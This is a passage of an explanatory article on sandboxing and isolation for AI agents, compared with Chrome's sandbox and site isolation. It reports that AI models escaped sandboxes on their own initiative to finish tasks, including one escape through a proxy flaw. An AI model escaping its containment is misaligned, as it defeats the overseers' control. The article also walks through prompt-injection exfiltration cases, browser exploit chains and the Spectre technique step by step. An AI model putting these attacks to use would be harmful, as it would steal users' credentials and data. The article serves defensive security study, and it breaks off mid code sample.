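An agent could get around this limit by placing two orders for $49, so ceLLMate can also count requests and allow only one.

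Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate's security by assuming that an injection had succeeded completely. Their scripts attempted 12 attacks on GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code, while ceLLMate enforced the permissions for commenting on or upvoting an issue. The attacks included deleting projects and stealing access tokens. ceLLMate blocked all 12 because each required an action that the permissions didn't include. Pages took 7.25% longer to load with 100 entries in the sitemap and 15% longer with 300, a small delay compared with the model's processing time.

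Meng and colleagues wrote ceLLMate's sitemaps by hand, with 51 entries for GitLab, and they expect each site's developers to write and maintain their own. Site owners were slow to adopt Content Security Policy, which asked for similar work. Where a sitemap is missing or wrong, the user must rely on the model again. ceLLMate doesn't yet cover WebSockets, connections that many sites use for live updates. It also refuses vague requests such as "Purchase a coffee maker", which gets no permissions because it names no shop, although people might want an agent to choose the shop.

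The models selected the right permissions in at least 94% of tasks. When they had to fill in details such as a price limit on shopping sites, their accuracy was between 81% and 97%. Some errors left the agent unable to finish and others gave it more freedom than it needed, which is why the user can correct them.

ceLLMate handles the delivery address better than a comparison of origins does, if the shop's sitemap distinguishes an order from a public reply. The agent gets permission to place the order, and the hostile review asks for an action that it can't perform. But ceLLMate doesn't track where data came from or examine the content of a permitted action. If the user's task is to comment on a GitLab issue, a planted instruction can tell the agent to put something private in that comment.

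SOPGuard could catch this when the private text comes from a different site, but a private issue and a public one on the same GitLab server share an origin, so text copied from one to the other could pass both checks. Trail of Bits demonstrated a theft within a single site, Instagram. The attacker sent the user a direct message, and when the user asked for a summary of recent messages, the agent collected the names of the user's contacts. If the agent had a tool for writing on the page, it could send the attacker those names through Instagram's chat.

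## Sandboxed processes, in browsers and around AI agents

Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent. The designers of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, made a similar assumption about their own code in 2008. Barth and colleagues considered an attacker who could exploit an unpatched vulnerability in the browser and whose malicious page the user had already opened. Such an attacker could usually take over the whole of Internet Explorer 7, Firefox 3 or Safari 3.1.

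Chromium's design was meant to stop this attacker from installing software that remains after the browser closes, recording what the user types in other programs, or reading files on the disk. It was not meant to stop phishing or to protect one website from an attacker who had broken in through another.

### The renderer and the browser process

The design splits the browser into two parts. The *renderer* parses HTML, decodes images, runs JavaScript and lays out the page. The *browser process*, which the 2008 paper calls the browser kernel, stores the cookies, passwords and browsing history, and handles the network, disk and screen. The renderer has about 1,000,000 lines of code and the browser process about 700,000, but the renderer contains most of the code that interprets complex untrusted input, where most browser vulnerabilities had historically been.

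The small icon that a site supplies for the browser to display shows how the halves work together:

1. The browser process downloads the icon file but doesn't decode it.
2. It passes the file to a renderer.
3. The renderer decodes the file and sends back a bitmap, a plain grid of coloured dots.
4. The browser process copies the bitmap into the browser's window.

The browser process has a sandboxed renderer decode the icon and send back a bitmap, because image formats are complicated and a hostile icon could exploit a bug in the decoder. Decoding the icon in the browser process would be simpler, but such an exploit would then give the attacker access to the passwords and the disk. When a renderer decodes the icon, the attacker gains control of only that renderer. The renderer can still send back any bitmap, but a grid of dots is so simple to read that there is little left to exploit. The attack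 will probably do no more than display an ugly icon.

This works only if an attacker gains little by taking over the renderer. Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) explains how the first version, for Windows, achieved that. Every Windows process carries an access token listing its owner, groups and privileges, and Windows compares the token with the access list attached to each file. Chrome strips the renderer's token of its privileges and groups. It also makes Windows run a second check, using a list containing only a "NULL user", to whom nobody grants access, so practically every request fails. The screen and keyboard have no access lists, so Chrome runs the renderer on a separate, invisible desktop where there is nothing to watch.

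The sandbox still had a few gaps. Many USB sticks used an old file system without access control lists, so a compromised renderer could read and write any file on them. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with all the user's privileges, because existing plug-ins wouldn't work inside it. An attacker could still use a flaw in Flash to install malware.

For nearly everything else, the renderer must send a message to the browser process, which decides what to do. The browser process passes on keystrokes only when the user is typing into the page, puts downloads in one designated folder, and refuses most requests for `file:` addresses, which would open files on the disk. When a user attaches a photograph to an email, the browser process displays the file picker and treats the user's choice as permission for that renderer to upload that file, so the user never sees a separate security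 prompt.

The messages that a sandboxed process sends to more trusted processes are the obvious next target for an attacker. A Chromium review guide therefore tells engineers to assume that the attacker fully controls the less trusted process and can send any message, including ones that the code as written would never produce.

### What the 2008 evaluation counted

Barth and colleagues took every vulnerability that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari patched in the year to July 2008 and worked out which half of Chromium each would have been in.

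| Part of Chromium | All vulnerabilities | Those allowing arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer | 87 | 38 |
| Browser process | 33 | 11 |
| Could not classify | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 129 | 54 |

The sandbox would have contained the 38 vulnerabilities in the renderer, about 70% of the most dangerous kind. Moving more code into the sandbox would not have helped much with the rest. Of the 11 in the browser process, eight came from passing badly checked input to the operating system, for instance when a link on a page opens another program. Some part of the browser has to make that call, and that part needs the privilege to do so.

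The 70% figure is less reliable than it looks. One Firefox entry often stood for 20 or 30 separate bugs, while makers of closed-source browsers didn't have to publish the bugs they found themselves, so the three browsers' counts aren't comparable. A count also treats all bugs as equal, although an attacker needs only one that works. Most importantly, the bugs came from browsers without this sandbox, whose attackers had no reason to look for holes in Chromium's message interface. The figure shows where the old bugs were, and the share of future attacks that would fail could differ.

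A bug the team found after building the sandbox is in some ways better evidence, though it is only one case. XML, a relative of HTML, lets a document include the contents of another address. Chromium's XML parser did not check whose address it was, so a hostile page could include and read a password file from the user's disk or a page from the user's bank. When the researchers tried this, the browser process blocked the request for the file, although nobody had designed it with this bug in mind. It still fetched pages from other websites, such as the bank's, because web pages routinely include content from other sites.

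### Chromium's Rule of 2

The reasoning behind the site icon later became a general policy. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells developers to pick no more than two of the following for any piece of code:

- untrustworthy input, which covers nearly everything from the internet;
- an unsafe language, such as C or C++, which doesn't stop a program from writing outside the memory it has set aside;
- high privilege, such as that of the browser process.

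The rule is mostly about memory errors, like the forgotten length check described earlier. As of March 2019, by Chromium's count, all but about five of its 130 public critical-severity bugs were obviously memory errors.

A developer whose code has all three properties can choose the easiest one to remove. Chromium rewrote its parser for JSON, a common data format, in the memory-safe language Rust, so the parser can now run in the browser process. Code that has to stay in C++ can run in a sandboxed process and return something simple, as with the icon. The third option is to accept only data that provably comes from a trusted company, such as Google's own updates to Chrome. Signatures worked badly for ActiveX, where anyone could become a signer for $20, but they work well for a browser maker checking its own updates.

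Chromium doesn't fully follow its own rule. According to its documentation, its network process on Windows is written in C++, reads data from any source and has no sandbox by default. The project elsewhere calls this combination "the doom zone", and says that insisting on the rule has kept developers from shipping features.

### The V8 sandbox

The renderer's weakest part is V8, the engine that runs JavaScript. Its developers reported in 2024 that every Chrome exploit caught in real use from 2021 to 2023 started with a memory corruption vulnerability in a renderer, and that 60% of those vulnerabilities were in V8.

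Rust would not fix enough of this problem. The developers explain why with an invented function that goes through a list and replaces every multiple of 15 with the word "fizzbuzz". The function converts each item to a number before testing it, and JavaScript lets a page supply its own code for that conversion. A hostile page can therefore put an item at position 100 whose conversion code shrinks the list to a single entry and then returns 15. The function then writes "fizzbuzz" at position 100, although the list now ends at position 0, and overwrites whatever has taken that memory.

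If a programmer had written this function in Rust, the language would have caught the bad write. But V8 turns much of a page's JavaScript into machine code while the page runs, and removes checks that seem redundant to make the code faster. If V8 wrongly rules out a change in the list's length, it leaves out the check. That is a logic error, which Rust doesn't prevent. Dropping this kind of compilation would help only partly, since about half of the bugs were elsewhere in V8. Dropping it and rewriting the rest in a safe language could work, but would slow heavy computation by a factor of 1.5 to 10 or more.

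So the developers applied containment again, inside the renderer. V8 reserves one terabyte of memory addresses and keeps JavaScript's objects there. An ordinary pointer can refer to any address in the process. Inside the V8 sandbox, an object instead stores a distance from the start of the reserved region, as a 40-bit number:

2⁴⁰ bytes = 1 terabyte

An attacker who overwrites that number can make it point anywhere in the region but not outside it. For the few things that must be stored outside the region, the object holds only a position in a table of approved pointers. These measures slow typical pages by about 1% or less.

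V8's developers test its sandbox by letting a simulated attacker read and write everything inside it, then looking for damage outside. In 2024 they compared the sandbox to a beta release and said it was not yet a strong boundary. Trusted code outside sometimes relied on a number stored inside, such as an object's property count, which an attacker could change. Most of the bugs they had found of this kind were simple missing checks, which ordinary tools can catch, and they hoped the sandbox would become easier to defend than V8 itself.

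### How an attacker gets out

An attacker who wants the whole computer now needs several exploits that work one after another. Groß (2024), in *The V8 Heap Sandbox*, lays out the usual chain, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A script on the page triggers a bug in V8 and corrupts some of its data.
2. The attacker uses the corrupted data to read and write memory throughout the renderer. The V8 sandbox is meant to stop the chain here, so this step now takes a second bug.
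3. With that access, the attacker runs machine code of their own in the renderer.
4. This code exploits a flaw in the outer sandbox, for example by sending the browser process a message that it handles wrongly, or by attacking the operating system directly.
5. The attacker's code now runs outside the sandbox.

The sandbox relies on Windows to refuse the renderer's requests, so a flaw in Windows can defeat it. Still, an attack that needed one bug in 2007 now needs about three, in different pieces of software, and fixing any of them stops the attack until the attacker finds a replacement. In the 2008 design, an attacker who only wanted cookies could stop at step 3.

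### Sandboxes around coding agents

Developers of coding agents have borrowed this defence almost unchanged. A coding agent writes software by running commands on the user's computer, and these commands can in principle do anything the user can. Anthropic's Claude Code at first let the model read files freely but required the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that users approved about 93% of these requests and reviewed them less carefully the more they saw.

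Anthropic then added a sandbox, using Seatbelt on Macs and a tool called bubblewrap on Linux. Commands inside it mostly run without asking for permission, and the number of prompts fell by 84%. Fewer prompts are more convenient and may well improve safety too, since people read prompts more carefully when they are rare, but Anthropic's figure doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stops.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, a sandboxed command can write only in the project's folder, a temporary folder and any others the user adds. Even within the project, it can't change Claude Code's settings files, because it might then grant itself more access the next time. Commands can reach the network only through a *proxy*, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each server's name against a list of allowed servers, which starts out empty. When a command needs a server that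 isn't on the list, Claude Code normally asks the user.

The limits on network and disk access depend on each other. A hijacked command could send the user's secret keys to an attacker if it had unrestricted network access, or alter a program that later runs outside the sandbox if it had unrestricted disk access.

An internal test in February 2026 shows the kind of attack these limits are suited to stopping. A researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among some routine setup steps, the prompt told the model to read the file holding the colleague's cloud passwords and send the contents to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Training the model to resist strangers' instructions didn't help, because the instruction came from the user. A network limit would block the transfer even if the model attempted it. By default, though, sandboxed commands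 can read the whole disk, including password files, so only the network limit would prevent the theft, and the deceived colleague might well approve the new server.

Claude Code's sandbox is also much easier to leave than Chrome's:

- It is off until the user turns it on, and it doesn't run on Windows itself.
- It covers only shell commands. The model's own tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, and add-on programs that connect it to other services run with the user's full access.
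- If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can propose running it again outside. The user usually has to agree, but an existing rule that allows the command also allows this.

A web page can't offer to rerun its script outside the sandbox. Chrome's designers could be that strict because pages had never been entitled to the user's files, whereas programmers' tools are often built to have unrestricted access to the machine. For example, Docker, which many programmers use to package software, doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox.

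Another difference is that an AI agent may try to escape its sandbox on its own initiative, whereas an ordinary web page doesn't search for browser bugs when something fails to load. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task that someone had legitimately given them. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) cites a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment through a flaw in the proxy that was its only exit. Anthropic has had trouble in similar places, reporting that the standard isolation tools held up while the parts it had written itself failed. There was a hint of the same pattern in Chromium's 2008 figures, where most of the browser process's worst vulnerabilities were in the code that passed untrusted input to the operating system.

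### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

On 31 October 2025 Meta adapted Chromium's rule to agents. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A**: it can process untrustworthy input;
- **B**: it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- **C**: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or another reliable form of checking. In Meta's example, a spam message tells an email assistant to collect its user's private messages and forward them to the attacker. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders (removing A), giving it no real private data (removing B), or letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (removing C).

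Meta's rule resembles Chromium's, but developers have to give up more to follow it. A Chromium developer can often keep both the untrusted input and the privilege by switching to Rust. An agent developer has no equivalent option, because no language model can be proven never to mistake data for instructions. Meta's rule in effect assumes the unsafe component is present and splits privilege into two parts, B and C, so whatever the developer removes is something the user might have wanted. Without A, the email assistant can't read a message from a new customer, and without B it has no mailbox to manage.

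In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Simon Willison called Meta's rule the best practical advice available. The rule was modeled partly on Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The trifecta covers only theft, and Willison liked that Meta's property C also covers other damage, such as deleting things. Willison then added an objection to the post. Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, yet an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do harm without any private data. For example, if an agent reads public bug reports and edits a company's public help pages, a hostile report could get it to publish a false support number. Meta might count the help pages as a sensitive system, which would give the agent property B as well, but by that standard almost anything worth changing is sensitive, and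 B and C are hardly separate properties.

The rule also applies one session at a time, but many agents now keep notes between sessions. Anthropic warns that an injection saved in these notes will load again whenever the agent starts. An agent could read a hostile page on Monday with no access to private data, then open the mailbox on Tuesday with the page's instruction already in its notes. To apply the rule properly, a developer would have to treat those notes as untrusted input.

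Teams of agents cause a similar problem. Alhindi built an imaginary firm's accounts department in which one agent reads suppliers' email, another checks invoices, a third approves payments and a fourth makes them. Text from an email can pass from agent to agent until it influences a payment, so the team may have all three properties even when no single agent does. To prevent this, Alhindi runs every agent and tool in its own compartment on seL4, a very small operating-system core with mathematical proofs of its main security properties. An agent can use a tool only if it holds a capability for that tool, and the developer can read the complete list of capabilities before the system starts. On the AgentDojo tasks, this design reduced the share of injections that succeeded from 48% to 7%.

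Under Meta's rule, the most useful agents fall back on human approval, which has the worst record of the rule's parts. Meta mentions that users may confirm warnings blindly, and Claude Code's 93% approval rate suggests that this is common.

### A mailbox the agent is allowed to use

Suppose an agent runs entirely inside a strict sandbox. It can read and write one folder, and it can connect only to `mail.example`, the user's email provider. The user asks it to answer routine messages about Thursday's meeting. One message, from an attacker, says that the caterers can't get in and asks for the door code, "which is in the building manager's email from last week". If the agent falls for it, the theft goes like this:

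1. The agent reads the attacker's message from `mail.example`, as the user asked it to.
2. It searches the mailbox and finds the door code. The old email is on the provider's server, so the agent opens no file outside its folder.
3. It replies to the attacker with the code. The connection goes to `mail.example`, which is on the list, and the provider sees a valid login.

The sandbox has not failed at any step. Stricter file limits would not prevent the theft, because it doesn't involve the user's files, and blocking `mail.example` would stop both the attack and the task. In Claude Code, an add-on program on the user's computer that handled the mail would run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point in terms of logins, noting that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions are authorised there.

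Something close to this happened to Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which ran code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The machine could connect to Anthropic's servers because the product needs them. An outside researcher showed that a file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to that account. The proxy let the files through because they were going to an approved address. "The sandbox worked perfectly," Anthropic wrote, "and yet the data was exfiltrated." Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced sandboxing for Claude Code that October, had said that even a successful injection would be "fully isolated".

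Anthropic fixed the leak with a proxy that accepts only the key belonging to the user's own session. That worked because the theft needed a different key from the one in legitimate traffic. A similar check wouldn't stop the theft of the door code, which leaves with the same login, through the same server and by the same "reply" function as an honest answer about the meeting. Restricting replies to people who have written to the user doesn't help either, because the attacker is one of them. Even Alhindi's much finer permissions control only which functions an agent may call, not whether a particular call is right, so the approval agent in the accounts department can still approve a false invoice.

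## Site isolation and the lesson of Spectre

Chrome's 2008 sandbox protected the user's files from web pages, but did much less to protect websites from each other. This became a serious weakness as people moved more of their private data from their disks to online accounts.

Chrome tried to give each site its own renderer but made many exceptions, and Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* lists the main ones. A page in a frame usually shared a renderer with the page around it, even if the two came from different sites. Most links opened in the same renderer as the page they were on. When too many renderers were running, Chrome reused existing ones to save memory. A hostile page could therefore bring a bank's page into its own renderer by loading it in a frame. Only the renderer's same-origin check then kept the two apart.

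An attacker who took over the renderer didn't need to load the bank's page, because they could ask the browser process for the bank's cookies, and it couldn't reliably tell that the request was false. One bug in the image-decoding code could be enough to let an attacker act as the user on any site where the user was logged in.

### Two attackers

Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, describe how Google closed this hole. They planned for two attackers with different powers.

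A *renderer exploit attacker* uses a bug in the renderer to bypass security checks or run their own code there. This attacker can read everything in the renderer's memory and send false messages to the browser process, such as a request for another site's saved passwords.

A *memory disclosure attacker* can read the renderer's memory but can't run arbitrary code or forge messages.

Chrome's engineers assume that the first attacker exists. Chromium's *Site Isolation* counts 56 potentially exploitable bugs in renderer components across five releases, Chrome 69 to 73. The number per release was not falling, despite years of training developers, testing the code automatically and paying outsiders to report bugs. The count includes only bugs that Google's staff had found or that others had reported to Google.

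The second attacker is weaker but harder to get rid of, because reading the memory may not require a browser bug. Browser designers did not foresee this before researchers published Spectre in January 2018.

### How Spectre works

A processor often has to wait for data from main memory. To avoid wasting that time, it predicts what the program will do next and starts doing it. If the prediction is right, the work is already done, and if it is wrong, the processor discards the results and continues from the correct place.

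Spectre exploits traces that the discarded work leaves behind. Consider this line, in which `list` holds numbers that the script is allowed to read and `probe` is a large array that also belongs to the script:

`if (i < list.length) { x = list[i]; y = probe[x * 4096]; }`

The `if` is a safety check that stops the script from reading past the end of the list. In simplified form, the attack gets around it like this:

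1. The script runs the line many times with valid values of `i`, so the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The script makes sure that no part of `probe` is in the *cache*, a small, fast memory where the processor keeps data it has used recently.
3. The script runs the line with an `i` far past the end of the list. That position holds something else in the renderer's memory, such as one byte of the bank's page.
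4. While the processor waits for the list's length, it predicts that the check will succeed and runs ahead. It reads the secret byte, which happens to be 83, and then reads place number 83 in `probe`. That brings place 83 into the cache.
5. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards `x` and `y`, so the script never receives either value.
6. The script times how long it takes to read each of the 256 places in `probe` that the byte could have selected. Place 83 is much faster than the rest because it is still in the cache, so the secret byte was 83.

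By repeating this with other values of `i`, the script can read the renderer's memory one byte at a time. (The multiplication by 4,096 spaces the places far enough apart that loading one doesn't bring its neighbours into the cache.)

The check in that line was correct, but the secret leaked anyway. The same problem affected every software check that kept one site from reading another's data inside a renderer, including the same-origin check. Until Spectre, browser designers had assumed that bug-free checks could protect data in a process that was also running untrusted code. They couldn't expect hardware makers to fix the problem completely, because speculative execution makes processors much faster.

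Spectre has several variants and a close relative, Meltdown, which exploits work a processor does after an instruction has caused an error. Some versions of both can read memory belonging to other processes or to the operating system.

### Three responses

Browser makers first tried to stop scripts from timing memory reads precisely. A read from the cache takes a few nanoseconds and a read from main memory takes roughly a hundred, so they made scripts' clocks tick only every 20 microseconds or even every millisecond, and added random variation. This didn't help enough, because although a difference of 100 nanoseconds is too small for a 20-microsecond clock to register, 200 such differences in a row add up to a full tick. Scripts can also build their own clocks, for example by having one script count upward in shared memory while another reads the count. Browser makers therefore disabled SharedArrayBuffer,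 the feature that let scripts share memory. This disrupted legitimate programs that depended on it, such as AutoCAD.

They also changed the compilers that turn JavaScript into machine code. A compiler can add an instruction that forces `i` back inside the list even while the processor is running ahead. But some of these changes slowed certain programs by up to 15%, and researchers kept finding new variants of the attack. A compiler would have to block every way of writing each variant. Chrome's JavaScript team eventually concluded that the approach was impractical.

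*Site isolation*, the third response, keeps other sites' data out of the renderer's memory instead of trying to stop the script from reading that memory. This works because the processor and operating system already maintain boundaries between processes, but can't distinguish the bank's data from the football page's within a single process.

Reis and colleagues compared the three responses on 11 known variants of Spectre and Meltdown. Seven can target data in the attacker's own process, though three of those matter only in browsers that use certain hardware features. Site isolation dealt with all seven. The compiler changes fully dealt with two, and the coarser clocks only partly dealt with any of them. Site isolation did nothing against attacks on data in other processes or the operating system, so those attacks required repairs made by others.

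In general, if designers can't rely on separation inside a shared space, they should keep secrets out of it. Reis and colleagues suggest that databases and document editors may need similar changes. A language model's context is also a shared space, since it holds private data and strangers' text in a single stream.

Google had been working on site isolation for years before it learned of Spectre. The project was meant to defend against bugs in the renderer, and companies could already turn on an early version in Chrome 63. It also worked against Spectre because its designers had focused on what an attacker could reach from inside a renderer, which didn't depend much on how the attacker got there.

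### One site per process

Site isolation has four main parts. The first three are enough to stop an attacker who can only read memory, and the fourth is meant to stop one who has taken over the renderer.

When a page starts to load, the browser process works out the page's site from its address and locks a renderer to that site. If the user goes from a football site to a bank's site in the same tab, Chrome has to switch renderers. Two tabs showing the same site can share a renderer.

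If the football page embeds the bank's site in a frame, the bank's renderer handles that frame. Separating frames this way was by far the hardest part of site isolation, because browser engines were designed before browsers used several processes and assumed that all of a page's frames were in one process. The football page's renderer now has only a placeholder for the bank's frame. When a script on the football page sends the frame a message with `postMessage`, the browser process delivers it to the bank's renderer. Each renderer draws its own part of the page and a separate process combines the parts, so the football page's renderer never receives an image of the bank statement.

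Dozens of ordinary features had to change too. To search for a word in a page, Chrome used to go through all the frames in turn. Now the browser process has to send the search to each renderer separately and combine the results, without revealing to one site whether the word appeared in another's frame.

**Filtering data before it arrives.** A page can request another site's data without opening it in a frame. Suppose the football page contains this tag:

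`<img src="https://bank.example/statement">`

The statement isn't a picture, so nothing appears on the screen. But without a filter, it would still reach the football page's renderer, where a Spectre attack could read it. *Cross-Origin Read Blocking* (CORB) blocks HTML, JSON and XML replies before they reach the renderer. These formats often contain private data, and a page has no legitimate reason to load them as pictures or scripts.

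But servers often label files incorrectly, and many sites load working scripts labeled as HTML. CORB therefore looks at the start of the file and usually blocks it only if the contents match the label. It blocks fewer than 1% of responses, while going by the labels alone would block 20% and break many sites. This check can let private data through when the contents are ambiguous. A site can prevent this by sending a `nosniff` header, which tells the browser to go by the label.

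The browser process keeps track of which site each renderer is locked to and no longer relies on what the renderer reports about itself. If the football page's renderer asks for the bank's cookies, the browser process refuses and can shut the renderer down, because a working renderer never makes such a request. The browser process applies similar checks to saved passwords, stored data and permission to use the camera, and it verifies the sender of a `postMessage`.

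### What it cost

The work took five years. About 350 people contributed, and they added or changed roughly 450,000 lines of code in 9,000 files.

To measure the effect on users, Google compared two equal groups of people running Chrome 69 on Windows, one with site isolation and one without, over two weeks in October 2018.

| Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Renderers running, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
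| Renderers running, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 |
| Memory per renderer, median | 87.2 MB | 42.3 MB |
| Total browser memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Time until a page first shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same, after pressing back or forward | 177 ms | 227 ms |

With site isolation, Chrome needed about 50% more renderers under heavy use, but total memory rose by only 9–13% because each renderer did less work. Page-load time rose by at most 2.25%. Chrome hides most of the delay by starting the new renderer while it waits for the network, and by keeping a spare one ready. Pages that the user goes back to slowed by up to 28%, because they often load from the local cache, with little network wait to hide the delay.

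The averages depend on how people browse. Reis and colleagues also loaded single pages with nothing else open, and one gaming site that needed ten renderers used 89% more memory. The increase is smaller for people with several tabs open because pages from the same site can share renderers.

It is harder to say how much site isolation improved security. From 2014 to 2018, Google found or received reports of 94 bugs that let a page get around the same-origin policy and read another site's documents. Site isolation is designed to make such bugs harmless. Chrome received nine of these reports in the six months before the mid-2018 launch and two in the six months after, and site isolation already protected against both of the later bugs. These numbers are small and count reports rather than attacks. Researchers may also have stopped looking for bugs that had become less useful. The engineers expected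 them to turn to flaws in site isolation itself, and had already fixed one that let an attacker get into a victim site's renderer.

### What still gets through

Chrome separates sites instead of origins, so a university's grading system and its students' pages can still share a renderer if both are under `example.edu`. Google chose sites because of an old exception to the same-origin policy that lets two pages from the same company shorten their domains and then read each other. The exception works only if both pages are in the same process, and up to 13.4% of page loads used it. According to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, Chrome now disables the exception unless a site asks to keep it, but still separates by site by default. Site owners can request a renderer for a single origin, though Chrome doesn't guarantee one.

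Images, video, stylesheets and scripts from other sites still enter the renderer, because pages have always been able to include them. Reis and colleagues count 14 bugs that let an attacker steal another site's images or media. A bank that serves a scanned cheque as an ordinary image therefore gets much less protection than one that puts the same details in a page, unless it sends a header that stops other sites from loading the image.

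Site isolation also depends on the operating system and processor to keep processes apart. Some attacks in the Spectre family cross the boundary between processes, and browser makers can't stop them alone. Stopping them requires changes to the operating system or to the processor's built-in software, and in some cases may require keeping untrusted code from sharing a processor core with other programs.

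Site isolation does not stop cross-site scripting, because the injected script runs in the target site's own renderer. It also does not stop cross-site request forgery, because the attacker doesn't need to read anything.

### Chrome, Firefox and Safari

Google introduced site isolation in stages, starting in Chrome 56 with extensions, the add-on programs that can have more privileges than a web page. In 2018, Chrome 67 separated all sites on desktop and laptop computers, but this protected users only from attackers who could read memory but not control a renderer. Chrome 77 added checks against attacker-controlled renderers in 2019. Once site isolation was on, Google removed the compiler changes and restored SharedArrayBuffer on computers. Today a page must opt in to a stricter mode before it can use SharedArrayBuffer. In that mode, it can load content from other origins only if those origins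 allow the content to be in the same process.

Phones have less memory and often shut down processes to free it, so pages have fewer processes to share. Chrome 77 brought partial site isolation to Android phones with at least 2 GB of memory. It isolated only sites that users log into and raised memory use by 3–5%. Chrome 92 added sites where people log in through another company's account. The remaining sites can share a renderer.

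Mozilla rebuilt Firefox in a similar way under the name Project Fission, and introduced it on computers in 2021. On 13 January, Firefox (2026) announced in the release notes for version 147 that it had added the desktop browser's safeguards to Android. But in *Fission goes live on Android*, a Mozilla employee who posts as owlish writes that version 147 contains the new architecture, while the release version leaves the isolation itself switched off. Users can turn on a partial form as an experiment, and Mozilla is asking them about crashes, battery use and missing browsing history. One user who tried it in September 2026 still found different sites in one process, because the experiment isolates only sites that Firefox considers high-value.

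| Browser | Sites kept in separate processes |
|---|---|
| Chrome on computers | All |
| Chrome on Android, 2 GB of memory or more | Mainly those the user logs into |
| Chrome on Android, less memory | No site isolation |
| Apps that show pages through Android WebView | No site isolation |
| Firefox on computers | All |
| Firefox on Android | Off by default |
| Safari | Probably off by default |

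Safari's position is less clear. WebKit's *Site Isolation* describes a three-step plan to put each site's frames in their own process, fix whatever that breaks, and then fix the loss of speed. In January 2025 the developers were on the second step. They summarise most of the remaining bugs as "we used to follow a pointer to another frame and now we can't". Vollan (2026), in *[Site Isolation] Partition Web process cache entries by main frame site*, records that they were also working on speed by January 2026. A code change by Suzuki (2026), in *[Site Isolation] Enable MultiProcessBackForwardCache automatically when Site Isolation is active*, shows that developers could still switch site isolation on or off in June 2026.

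WebKit's (2026) announcement of Safari 27.0, published on 17 September, has no heading for site isolation, although Apple could have turned it on without mentioning it in a heading. iPhone users can't get the protection by switching to Chrome either, because Chrome for iOS is built on WebKit and Chromium lists it among the versions without site isolation.

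## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts

Chrome's engineers responded to Spectre by controlling what entered a renderer, because they couldn't enforce a boundary inside it. The same approach seems appropriate for a language model's *context*, the text it works from, because anything in the context can influence everything the model does next.

Just as a processor can't distinguish one site's data from another's within a process, the program around a model can't determine from outside which sentences in the context led to a particular output. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from the strict rule that SOPGuard's designers avoided, under which one untrusted email makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) traces this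 kind of mixing to the basic design of computers, which keep code and data in the same memory.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to how attacks work. Spectre lets a script read the process's memory directly, whereas an attacker who plants a sentence has to get the model to do the reading and acting. The attacker needs no exploit to get the sentence into the context, but the model may ignore it, especially after training against such attacks. Separation also restricts an agent more than a browser, because people often ask an agent to combine a stranger's text with their own, while a football page hardly ever needs the bank's data.

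Meta's Rule of Two lets a developer keep private data away from a model that reads untrusted text. Several other designs instead prevent the model that can act from reading that text.

### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant between two models. The *privileged* model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A *controller*, which is ordinary software, carries material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, it goes like this:

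1. The privileged model requests the latest email.
2. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name `$VAR1` and tells the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

If an email contains an instruction to delete the whole mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. The privileged model doesn't see the quarantined model's summary of the email either, because the summary might repeat the instruction. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

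Chrome handles a site's icon in much the same way, but its sandboxed renderer returns only a grid of pixels. English text can't be made that simple, so Willison's privileged model has to work without that text in its input.

Willison also called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets hostile text reach the privileged model defeats the protection. The quarantined model's output can also deceive the user. For example, a hostile email could add an instruction to the summary that the user should paste a block of scrambled text into a website to get a funny picture, when that text actually contains the user's private data.

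### CaMeL, step by step

In 2025 Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues that builds on the dual-LLM pattern and fixes a flaw in it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes the paper's example. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address.

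Under the dual-LLM pattern, the quarantined model reads the notes and extracts the address. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model never sees the address, so it would then follow its plan and send the document to the attacker.

CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language. Simplified, the program for this request might be:

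```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
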